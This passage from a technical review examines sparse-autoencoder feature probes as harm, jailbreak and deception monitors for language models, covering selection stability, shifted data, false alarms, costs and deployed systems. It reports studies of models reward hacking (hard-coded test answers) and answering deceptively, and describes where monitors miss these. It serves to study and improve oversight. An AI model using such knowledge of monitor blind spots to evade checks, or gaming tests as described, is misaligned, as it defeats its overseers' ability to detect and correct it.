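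These repairs are easier than repairing a harm monitor because the researchers knew in advance that gender was the wrong cue and had balanced biographies to confirm that the repairs worked. A team facing new jailbreaks may have neither advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a repair without knowing the shortcut. For each of three tasks on which sparse probes had transferred badly, they took the eight features with the largest difference of class means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature, and OpenAI's o1 model ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to mark down features that might fail after the shift. The researchers then compared a probe on all eight features with a probe on only the top-ranked one:

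| Task | Shifted test data | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | French translations | +0.024 |
| Does one text logically follow from another? | Harder examples | +0.052 |
| Is this person a politician? | Altered names or characters | −0.077 |

The paper's main text calls the last change an increase, but it must be a decrease, because the same text concludes that the task needs all eight features and the appendix says that pruning failed on that task.

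Even the successful repairs were small. In the French test, pruning recovered only a small part of the loss because the top-ranked feature was the one that works in English but not in French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", didn't indicate this, and removing the other seven features couldn't add one that worked in both languages.

The judge also ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, even though that feature had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French data, narrowly ahead of the top-ranked one. The researchers suspect that the feature's description was incomplete or that the test set had a quirk. The judge that Yoo and Skapars used to choose principal components also gave a low rating to a component that helped.

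Fomin tried removing shortcuts without relying on descriptions. In his Gemma 3 27B probe, he zeroed the features whose weights depended on particular datasets. Accuracy on unseen datasets rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

### What does a list of features explain?

Suppose a monitor flags a prompt and reports that a weapons feature was active. A reviewer might conclude that the feature raised the monitor's score, that it affects what the language model will do, or that it really responds to weapons, but each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

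A sparse monitor's score can be explained exactly, because each feature adds its weight times its value. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 1.5 adds 3.

A dense probe's score splits less neatly. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, then

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + \text{constant}$$

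The features explain the sum, but the second term has no features to name. An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* shows how large it can be. The researchers took a published deception probe for the language model Qwen3-8B and used it to tell correct code from code with hard-coded answers that passes only the visible tests. They then measured the probe's average margin, which is how far its score lies from the decision boundary:

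| Input to the probe | Average margin | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 3.84 | 100% |
| SAE reconstruction | 1.00 | 26% |
| Reconstruction error | 2.84 | 74% |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the raw activations. Choosing the features with a learned mask gave the same pattern, with 50 features flipping 32.7% of predictions on the reconstruction and 2.1% on the raw activations. We would expect this from the margins, because removing the entire reconstruction would still leave an average margin of 2.84. A team that tested only the reconstruction would wrongly conclude that it had found what the probe depends on.

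The list of features can also depend on an arbitrary setting. The same researchers trained logistic probes to tell true statements from false ones, using different penalties. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the top 30 features changed a great deal. The Jaccard index between the penalised and unpenalised probes' lists was 0.62 with a weak penalty and 0.07 with a strong one.

**Explaining the model's behaviour.** A feature can affect a probe's score without affecting what the language model does. In its main experiment, *Decodability is Not Causality* tested this on Gemma 2 9B, which had instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers removed 16 features at a time and measured how often the model's answer changed and how far the score of a truth probe moved:

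| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with the probe and important to the model's answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as much as those in the second row, but changed only half as many answers. The mask changed the most answers because it accounted for both how strongly each feature fires and how closely it aligns with the probe. A probe can therefore help find features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone identify them poorly.

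Removing features can also change the model's answers without making it honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing features of the second type turned 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A monitor can detect harm without identifying its causes, so a reviewer can be misled by treating a list of its features as evidence of what the model was doing. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), for example, re-examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks. Adjusting the 21 that responded mainly to a token's position improved the defence substantially, while adjusting the four that responded to content had almost no effect.

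Testing features one at a time doesn't settle the question either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes that features can reinforce or suppress one another in the model's later computation. Their combined effect on the model may therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects, even though a sparse monitor adds up their contributions to compute its score.

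A feature's description may be wrong even when the feature works well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who trusted that description would probably remove the monitor's best feature.

Labels can also be too vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels, with 101 features labelled simply "plural nouns". Two features labelled "weapons" could likewise respond to quite different text, and a reviewer who saw only the labels wouldn't know.

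Reviewers usually judge a feature by the passages on which it fires most strongly, but those passages don't show when it fails to fire. According to *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), features in TopK SAEs may look readable on these passages but stop firing when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. The problem is concentrated in rare features, which may include those for rare harms.

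A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input well without learning meaningful features. In a test on synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### Detecting with a dense probe and explaining with features

Some researchers propose using a dense probe to detect harm and SAE features only to explain its decisions. Rahman describes one such system, InterpGuard, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* A linear probe on raw activations scores every prompt. The system runs the SAE only on prompts the probe flags, then looks up the public descriptions of the most active features. This avoids the weaker detection that Rahman found with SAE probes.

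Rahman reports that 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features. That figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. A chemistry teacher's question about explosives would probably activate a feature for explosives. If such features appeared in 90% of false alarms, seeing one would hardly help a reviewer tell a false alarm from a real threat.

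InterpGuard lists the features that are active on the prompt, whether or not they influenced the probe. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* describes a different design, based on Fomin's work at the company. A second classifier, trained on SAE features, runs alongside the dense probe and supplies the explanation. For an invented role-play prompt about building a bomb, it listed features for robot role-play, attempts to make a model adopt an uncensored persona, and questions about making explosives. The explanation is meant to tell a customer why the system flagged a conversation without anyone having to read the conversation. Zenity Labs acknowledges that many features fire and that some are unclear or off topic.

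This explanation describes the SAE classifier's decision, which may differ from the dense probe's. In Fomin's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the two used different layers. On his large dataset of hidden malicious instructions, the dense probe was 63% accurate and the SAE classifier 26%, so the SAE classifier must have got at least 37 of every 63 prompts wrong that the dense probe got right. Its features can't explain why the dense probe was right about those prompts.

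Fomin also tried to keep dataset quirks out of the explanations. He multiplied each feature's contribution by its retention $r_j$, the measure he had used to find shortcuts:

$$\text{influence}_j = z_j\,w_j\,r_j$$

The adjustment changed which features ranked in the top 20 for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for those that replaced them. But the classifier still computes its score from the original weights, so if a shortcut caused a false alarm, the adjusted explanation might hide the feature responsible. Fomin did not test whether people find the new rankings more useful.

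If an SAE and a dense probe use the same layer, a team can check how well the SAE accounts for a particular flag by running the probe on both the raw activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. The team can then show the reviewer how much of the probe's margin remains with the reconstruction. If only 26% remains, as with the deception probe on average, the features are at best a partial explanation of the flag.

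Explanations may be most useful when a team reviews many of them together. If a formatting feature keeps appearing in false alarms, the team can examine the training data and retrain the dense probe, much as Smith and colleagues did before their main experiments. But a system that explains only flagged prompts gives no such clue about the harmful prompts it misses.

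## Can the choice of features be made more reliable?

A team can catch a bad choice of features by reading them afterwards, or try to prevent one by changing the selection method, the training data or the dictionary. Each of these changes addresses a different fault, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulations, genetics or tasks unrelated to safety.

### Correlated features

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, replaces the lasso's penalty with two terms:

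$$\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

The elastic net's squared term favors spreading weight across near-copies of a feature. Suppose two weapons features are identical and have a total weight of 1. The sum of absolute weights is the same however they divide that total, but the sum of squares is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally. The elastic net therefore selects both, and in stability selection each can reach a selection frequency near 1 instead of 0.5.

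However, the elastic net selects more features, and irrelevant ones can enter more easily. In the earlier three-feature example with a correlation of 0.4, the lasso left out the military-manuals feature. With $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both at 0.1, the elastic net shrinks the two relevant weights to 0.82, compared with 0.9 for the lasso. This makes the leftover larger, and its covariance with the manuals feature is about 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the feature enters.

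Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, instead try to keep only the most promising of several correlated features. They first rank all the features with a method related to ridge regression, which takes correlations into account. They then run a lasso with the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j\Big(1-\frac{1}{r_j}\Big)|\beta_j|$$

where $r_j$ is the feature's rank. The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it.

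In the three-feature example with a correlation of 0.6, this keeps the manuals feature out if that feature ranks last. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the only leftover signal is 0.05 from the second feature. The covariance of this signal with the manuals feature is 0.03, well below that feature's limit of 0.067. But if the manuals feature ranks first, as it tends to under the difference of class means, it has no penalty and enters every time.

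Nouraie and colleagues simulated data with 100 examples and 1,000 features in five groups, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.99 within each group and one relevant feature per group. They measured stability on a scale where 1 means every subsample gives the same features and values near 0 mean agreement is about what chance would produce. The Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75 and identified the relevant features more accurately than the ordinary lasso. Another method, which based its weights on an initial lasso fit, was more stable than the Stable Lasso but chose features very poorly. On gene measurements from 60 mice, the highest stability was 0.054 for the lasso and 0.85 for the Stable Lasso.

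Those stability scores are partly a product of the method. The researchers computed the ranking once on the full dataset and used it in every subsample, so the subsamples were not independent tests. They acknowledge that any fixed set of unequal weights tends to raise stability, and that bad weights can make the lasso consistently select irrelevant features. A team would have to redo the ranking inside each half of the data to keep stability selection's error bound.

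Cluster stability selection, the method that Faletto and Bien propose for the vote-splitting problem, counts how often the lasso selects at least one feature from a group. In the earlier example, each run selected one of two near-identical weapons features, so both missed the threshold. Counting them as a group changes the result:

| Candidate | Selection frequency | Result at $\pi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
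| Weapons A or B | 1.00 | Kept |
| Fiction | 0.95 | Kept |

The monitor then uses a weighted average of the features in each group. One option is to weight features by their selection frequencies, which here gives A and B equal weight. If A and B are noisy copies of the same signal, the ideal weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances. With variances of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, A would get 75% of the weight and B 25%.

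The error bound carries over, with the number of groups $K$ replacing the number of features:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)K}$$

Here $q$ is the average number of groups selected per run, and $V$ is the number of kept groups that the lasso would select with probability at most $q/K$ from a new dataset half the size of the original. Merging 16,384 features into 8,000 groups roughly doubles the bound, from 0.19 to 0.39 when $q = 50$ and $\pi = 0.9$. As before, the bound guarantees only that the selection is repeatable.

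To form the groups, a team could put together SAE features that fire together on unlabelled text. This would group near-copies. It would not group a firearms feature with an explosives feature that split from the same broader feature, because the two rarely fire on the same token. Averaging those two would also halve the signal whenever only one of them fired.

### Selecting on several datasets

To remove shortcuts, a team can select features separately on several datasets and keep only those that predict harm in the same direction in every dataset. This assumes that real signs of harm relate to the label in the same way everywhere, including in live traffic, while shortcuts vary from dataset to dataset.

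Suppose a formatting feature fires on 5% of harmful prompts and 60% of harmless ones in one dataset, but on 40% of both in another. Checking the second dataset would eliminate it. But if every dataset pairs plainly written harmful requests with neatly formatted harmless ones, adding more of them won't eliminate the feature. Datasets sharing this pattern is a real risk because researchers reuse the same sources. For example, Smith and colleagues took harmless prompts from Alpaca, as did Wang, Wei and colleagues.

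The rule also needs a lot of data. Most of Fomin's test sets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a team couldn't select features on each one separately. By the earlier estimate, stability selection needs a feature to fire on about 48 harmful prompts, or about 190 across four datasets. A feature for nerve agents would fail the test if only one dataset covered chemical weapons, even if it worked perfectly there.

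Results from language-model probes suggest that requiring success on every target would discard too much. A second labelled dataset could have helped Heindrich and colleagues identify the few answerability features that transferred. But Yoo and Skapars' deception probe would have had no components left under the strict requirement, because their search chose none for all three targets.

Even removing every shortcut might not help much. Kantamneni and colleagues gained so little from pruning suspicious features that they concluded spurious correlations were not the main reason sparse probes did badly on shifted data. Selecting features across datasets also can't supply one that the dictionary lacks.

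### Redesigned dictionaries

Pooling features that recur across seeds and finetuning SAEs on chats have each helped somewhat. Other researchers have changed how the SAE itself works.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) looks for conditions under which two training runs must give nearly the same features. It starts from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The problem is similar for an SAE, which has to reconstruct a few thousand activation coordinates from a few active features out of many thousands.

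A two-dimensional example shows why the answer may not be unique. Suppose three features have the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

and at most two can be active. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ is exactly $d_3$, but it is also exactly $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2$. A monitor that relies on the third feature would detect the input under one description and miss it under the other, even though the dictionary is the same.

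The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every vector $z$ with few non-zero entries, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\delta$ is small. In other words, any small set of features must be nearly perpendicular. The example fails because $z = (0.6, 0.8, -1)$ is not zero but $Dz$ is. Checking every small set is infeasible in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for sets formed by combining the active features of two real inputs. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct activations accurately and see sufficiently varied data, their features and feature values nearly match.

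They tested three successive changes on Pythia 160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 features with 40 active per token. After matching the features of SAEs from different seeds, they measured the overlap between the sets active on the same token:

| SAE design | Overlap between seeds | Sparse-probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.40 | 90.9% |
| Features can also be negative | 0.63 | 90.6% |
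| As above, with a penalty for overlapping directions | 0.53 | 90.7% |
| As above, with a multi-step encoder | 0.38 | 90.8% |

On a real language model, simply allowing negative values gave the best result, while the full design was slightly less consistent than the ordinary SAE. On synthetic data with randomly chosen directions, the full design raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1. The theory therefore works when the data fit its assumptions, but the gain on the real model was partial and didn't improve probes.

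*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses feature absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. The method replaces 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis, so words that usually appear together do so less often. This reduced absorption in the sparsest SAEs tested. It also raised the average AUROC of SAE probes on eight shifted datasets by 1.5 percentage points for Pythia 160M and 2.4 for Gemma 2 2B, though probes on raw activations still did better.

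In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) change how an SAE selects its active features. In an ordinary TopK SAE, a feature can be selected because its encoder row is long or the constant added to its score is high, even if it matches the activation poorly. Their matched-filter SAE first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then scores each feature only by how far the result extends in the feature's direction. They also tried removing directions that, on average, have little effect on the model's output.

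The new SAEs beat the available alternatives at sparse probing on SAEBench, whose 36 tasks include identifying professions, product categories and programming languages. Their gains were marginal on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. When both had dictionaries of about 32,000 features, an older design matched the new SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and beat them at another. The new SAEs also beat probes on raw activations on SAEBench, but those probes could use only as many activation coordinates as the SAE probes used features, which makes them much weaker competitors than a full dense probe.

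Redesign may have limits. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that the objective of reconstructing activations from few features can itself favour merging or splitting the true features. More data and better training wouldn't correct this, because the SAE would already be doing what its objective rewards.

### Detecting harms absent from the training data

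All these methods need examples of harm. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, model only safe data and flag whatever looks unusual. Their simpler method has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on the last token of each safe response. The team at ETH Zürich collected about 206,000 responses per model and used 80% of them for fitting.
2. Sort the feature vectors into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points, and record each cluster's average vector $\mu_c$.
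3. Find the features that fire most often over all the safe data and keep the top 25 to 400 as a mask $M$.
4. Assign each new response to the cluster with the nearest average.
5. Add up its differences from that average over the features in the mask, and flag the response if the total is above a threshold:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j\in M}|z_j - \mu_{c,j}|$$

The method is based on local sparsity, which means that similar inputs tend to share a small set of active features, but the set differs between kinds of input. In one illustration, the 200 most frequent features from each cluster added up to about 3,000 different features across all clusters.

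A sparse probe uses one fixed handful of features and weights each feature the same way in every text. A violence feature with a value of 3 adds as much to a recipe's score as to a crime story's. The cluster method compares the value with what is normal for similar text. If the feature averages 3 in the crime-fiction cluster and 0 in the cooking cluster, it adds nothing to the story's score and 3 to the recipe's. The method can therefore react to a harm that nobody has labelled, as long as the harm makes the response unusual for its cluster.

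Chen and colleagues tested the method on harmful-content requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. They compared it with a linear probe that used all the SAE features and had labelled harmful examples:

| Model | AUROC, safe data only | AUROC, labelled probe | Recall at 5% false positives, safe data only | Recall at 5% false positives, labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.98 | 29% | 88% |
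| Ministral 8B | 0.91 | 0.99 | 68% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 | 0.99 | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 | 0.98 | 26% | 94% |

A linear probe on raw activations, also trained with labels, scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The differences in recall are much larger than one would expect from the differences in AUROC. The method also had some indirect help from harmful examples, because the researchers used AUROC to choose the number of clusters and the mask size.

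Local sparsity may not explain the results. The method uses the same mask for every cluster, so only the averages are local. Giving each cluster its own mask, made of that cluster's most frequent features, lowered the mean AUROC on the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790, although a more elaborate method with learned masks reached 0.909. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations, with no SAE, scored 0.903.

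A reviewer would also learn little from the list of active features. Safe and unsafe responses in the same cluster mostly activated the same features in the mask, with a median Jaccard index of at least 0.94 for every model. They differed mainly in how strongly those features fired.

The method's biggest weakness is that it can't distinguish harmful inputs from unfamiliar kinds of harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless data to the test, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, the method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones.

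The researchers largely fixed this by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. This worked because the harmful and the new harmless responses were concentrated in different clusters. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, and 1% of the harmful data is about 3,000 examples. The results therefore show that the method can adapt to a new harm once a team has labelled examples of it, but they don't show that it can detect one without such examples.

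### A test protocol

A team could combine the better-supported remedies in the following test. Steps marked "inference" rest on the arguments above rather than on a published test with SAE probes.

1. Collect several datasets for the same harm, each with harmful and harmless prompts in similar formats. Set aside one complete dataset and one type of harm for the final test. Fomin's results show how much ordinary cross-validation can overstate performance on new sources.
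2. Read the features that differ most between the classes and correct any quirks they reveal in the data, as Smith and colleagues did.
3. Group features that are near-copies, using unlabelled text. (Inference)
4. Run cluster stability selection on the combined training sets, fixing $q$ and $\pi$ in advance and giving each dataset the same balance of classes. (Inference: the evidence for this method comes from simulations and genetics.)
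5. Drop any group that clearly predicts harm in one training dataset and harmlessness in another. Keep groups that rarely fire in some datasets, since they may track a rare harm. (Inference)
6. Fit a sparse probe on the remaining groups and a dense probe with attention pooling on the same prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a weaker baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are.
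7. Set both thresholds on separate harmless prompts to give the same false-positive rate, then compare recall on the dataset and the type of harm that were set aside. For a target of 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless prompts would produce only about ten false alarms.
8. Repeat the selection on non-overlapping halves of the prompts and with SAEs from other seeds. Report the overlap between the selected groups alongside the range of recall. (Inference)
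9. If unfamiliar harms are a concern, add a score based on safe data and use it to send conversations for review, not to block them. (Inference, though Chen and colleagues also advise against relying on such a score alone.)

If the dense probe catches clearly more harm in step 7, the team should deploy it and use the sparse features to check its training data.

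## Do sparse probes meet the demands of live use?

A monitor in live use checks every exchange on a service, and almost all of those exchanges are harmless. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Let $h$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is

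$$\frac{h\,r}{h\,r + (1-h)\,f}$$

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has 90% recall. In a million exchanges, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The false-positive rate determines how many harmless ones it flags with them:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

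Harm can be about this rare on a real service. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its new Sol model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns, or roughly one in 11,600, would violate its harassment policy. This is a rate of harmful answers, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests would face a different rate.

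AUROC can hide how badly a probe does at such low false-positive rates. If the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves with the same spread, each AUROC corresponds to these levels of recall:

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |

Smith and colleagues' dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but about 0.95 when applied to the SAE's reconstruction. Under the bell-curve assumption, that drop would cut recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 90% to less than 25%.

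Real scores may look quite different, especially for a sparse probe, because it gives the same low score to every exchange in which none of its features fire. If those features almost never fire on harmless text, the probe could do better at very low false-positive rates than its AUROC suggests, but nobody has measured this.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or over a whole conversation or task. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 2% of harmless conversations with 20 steps but 39% of harmless agent tasks with 500. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the Astra model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action, but a task run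 through the API stops.

### Staged monitoring

A staged system runs a probe that needs little compute on everything and sends only what the probe flags to a reviewer that needs more. The probe can then have a low threshold for flagging, because its false alarms use some extra compute but needn't interrupt anyone.

A probe with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would send the reviewer 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones from the same million. If the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, the whole system catches 90 harmful exchanges with 100 false alarms. That matches the last row of the first table, though the probe alone falls far short of it. If the reviewer uses as much computing as the monitored model, reviewing every exchange would double the total computing, while reviewing 5% of them adds about 5%.

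The 0.2% figure is optimistic, since the harmless exchanges that reach the reviewer are the ones the probe scored as harmful. The reviewer also never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe misses. On the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only 75% of harmful exchanges at a 5% false-positive rate, so the system would miss at least a quarter of them even with a perfect reviewer. A sparse probe in this role needs very high recall at a lenient threshold, which is easier to achieve than high recall at a strict one but still hard on unfamiliar inputs.

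### Running costs

The computing that a probe needs depends mainly on how many directions it has to measure. These are the multiplications per token for Gemma 2 9B, which itself needs roughly nine billion:

| Monitor | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 3,584 | 0.00004% |
| 20 features, each with its own threshold | About 72,000 | 0.0008% |
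| All 16,384 features | About 59 million | 0.7% |
| All features of a million-feature dictionary | Over 3.5 billion | About 40% |

A sparse probe on JumpReLU features needs 20 times as much compute as a dense linear probe, but both amounts are negligible. A sparse probe on TopK features needs the full encoding, which is practical with 16,384 features but not with a million. A team deploying a sparse probe should therefore prefer an SAE with a separate threshold for each feature, such as a JumpReLU SAE.

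*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends SAE probes over raw-activation probes when inference compute is limited. It recommends them for their better detection, even though an SAE probe with about 1,000 features needs at least 1,000 times as many multiplications per token as a dense linear probe.

### What developers run in 2026

Several large developers use activation probes, usually as one stage among several. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response.

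OpenAI also added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and the lower-cost GPT-5.6 Terra for sensitive domains such as cybersecurity. They run during generation and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, an alarm pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's internal or external probes are dense or sparse.

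Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ are all dense. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes how they go beyond a linear probe on a single token. Google DeepMind developed ways of combining evidence across tokens that still work in long conversations, while Anthropic's probe joins the activations of several layers and updates its score as the text arrives. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety papers, concludes from the two projects that pairing a probe with a classifier can greatly reduce computation and lower the error rate.

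Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the signal as a direction in activation space, found by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, and a probe that reads such a direction is dense.

Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. At a 50% base rate, 99% of alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, compared with 0.9% when harm occurs once in 10,000 exchanges. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and find faulty tasks.

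| System | Use | Type of probe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal agents | First layer of monitoring | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Live, during generation | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Live | Dense |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Jailbreak defence | Dense |
| Goodfire, reward hacking | Proposed for training runs | Dense |
| Goodfire and Rakuten, personal data | Live | SAE features, without a small limit |

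As of December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a live safety monitor that uses only a handful of sparse features. The last row describes the closest case.

### Rakuten's detector for personal data

In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten began using SAE probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents, so it could filter that information out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls this the first known business use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and wrote the study with its customer, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

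The detector had to run on every message, in English and Japanese, and miss as little as possible. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train it on Rakuten's real messages and used only synthetic ones. This created a distribution shift, a problem many companies face.

The probes read Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model (a sidecar) that runs alongside the one answering the user. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of this model, using English and Japanese web text. A classifier then labelled each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

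Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, and kept the best for each kind of input, which was a random forest for SAE features and boosted trees for raw activations. It also trained attention probes on both kinds of input and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task.

Goodfire tested the detector on synthetic messages like the training data, on a mixture that included synthetic messages made to resemble Rakuten's traffic, and on real production messages. It measured recall by both exact and partial matches. An exact match required the detector to find the precise boundaries of an item, such as a full address, while a partial match required it to mark at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any kind.

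On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the raw-activation and attention probes, and its performance dropped much less between synthetic and real data. It did as well as the fine-tuned DeBERTa on exact matches but worse on partial ones. SAE probes also did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. They had no advantage on English-only synthetic data.

This is some of the best evidence that SAE features can help under a real distribution shift, and Goodfire was surprised by it. The company suggests several reasons why its result differs from most earlier ones:

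- The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies.
- Its SAE was small for the size of the model, which may have reduced feature splitting.
- The probes classified single tokens, while most earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The case provides much less evidence about monitors built on a few features, because the random forest could use all 32,768 of them. Goodfire says that the features it used were very interpretable but does not report the analysis. Personal data is also easier to detect than harmful intent, since an email address is recognisable from its form, whatever the sender wants.

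Goodfire reports that using the SAE probe to find personal data costs a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The saving comes from running the probe on a small sidecar model, so a dense probe on the same model would offer it too. Prompting the sidecar model to do the same task gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe.

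The fine-tuned DeBERTa was at least as accurate and even smaller, so Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. In favor of probes, it argues that a company already running a sidecar can add a detector for another kind of data at almost no extra cost, without affecting the existing ones.

### Do probes catch more than the model's own refusals?

A harm monitor is most useful on requests that the model would otherwise answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 language models, using reworded prompts, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught.

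The results depended on where the monitor read the activations. At the end of the user's instruction, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. At that position, one existing monitor, Latent Guard, was worse at ranking prompts by harm than a classifier that uses only words and word pairs, on every model. Just before the reply began, monitors caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

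A monitor that catches 44 of every 100 harmful prompts, when the model refuses 32, must catch at least 12 of the 68 that the model answers. But Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so some of the "answers" were refusals in other words, or replies that hedged or removed the harmful part. These replies account for some of the monitor's gain over the model's own refusals.

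They also checked whether a monitor judges the request or merely detects that the model is about to refuse. For each pair of models, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered, and measured how well each model's monitor predicted that model's own refusals:

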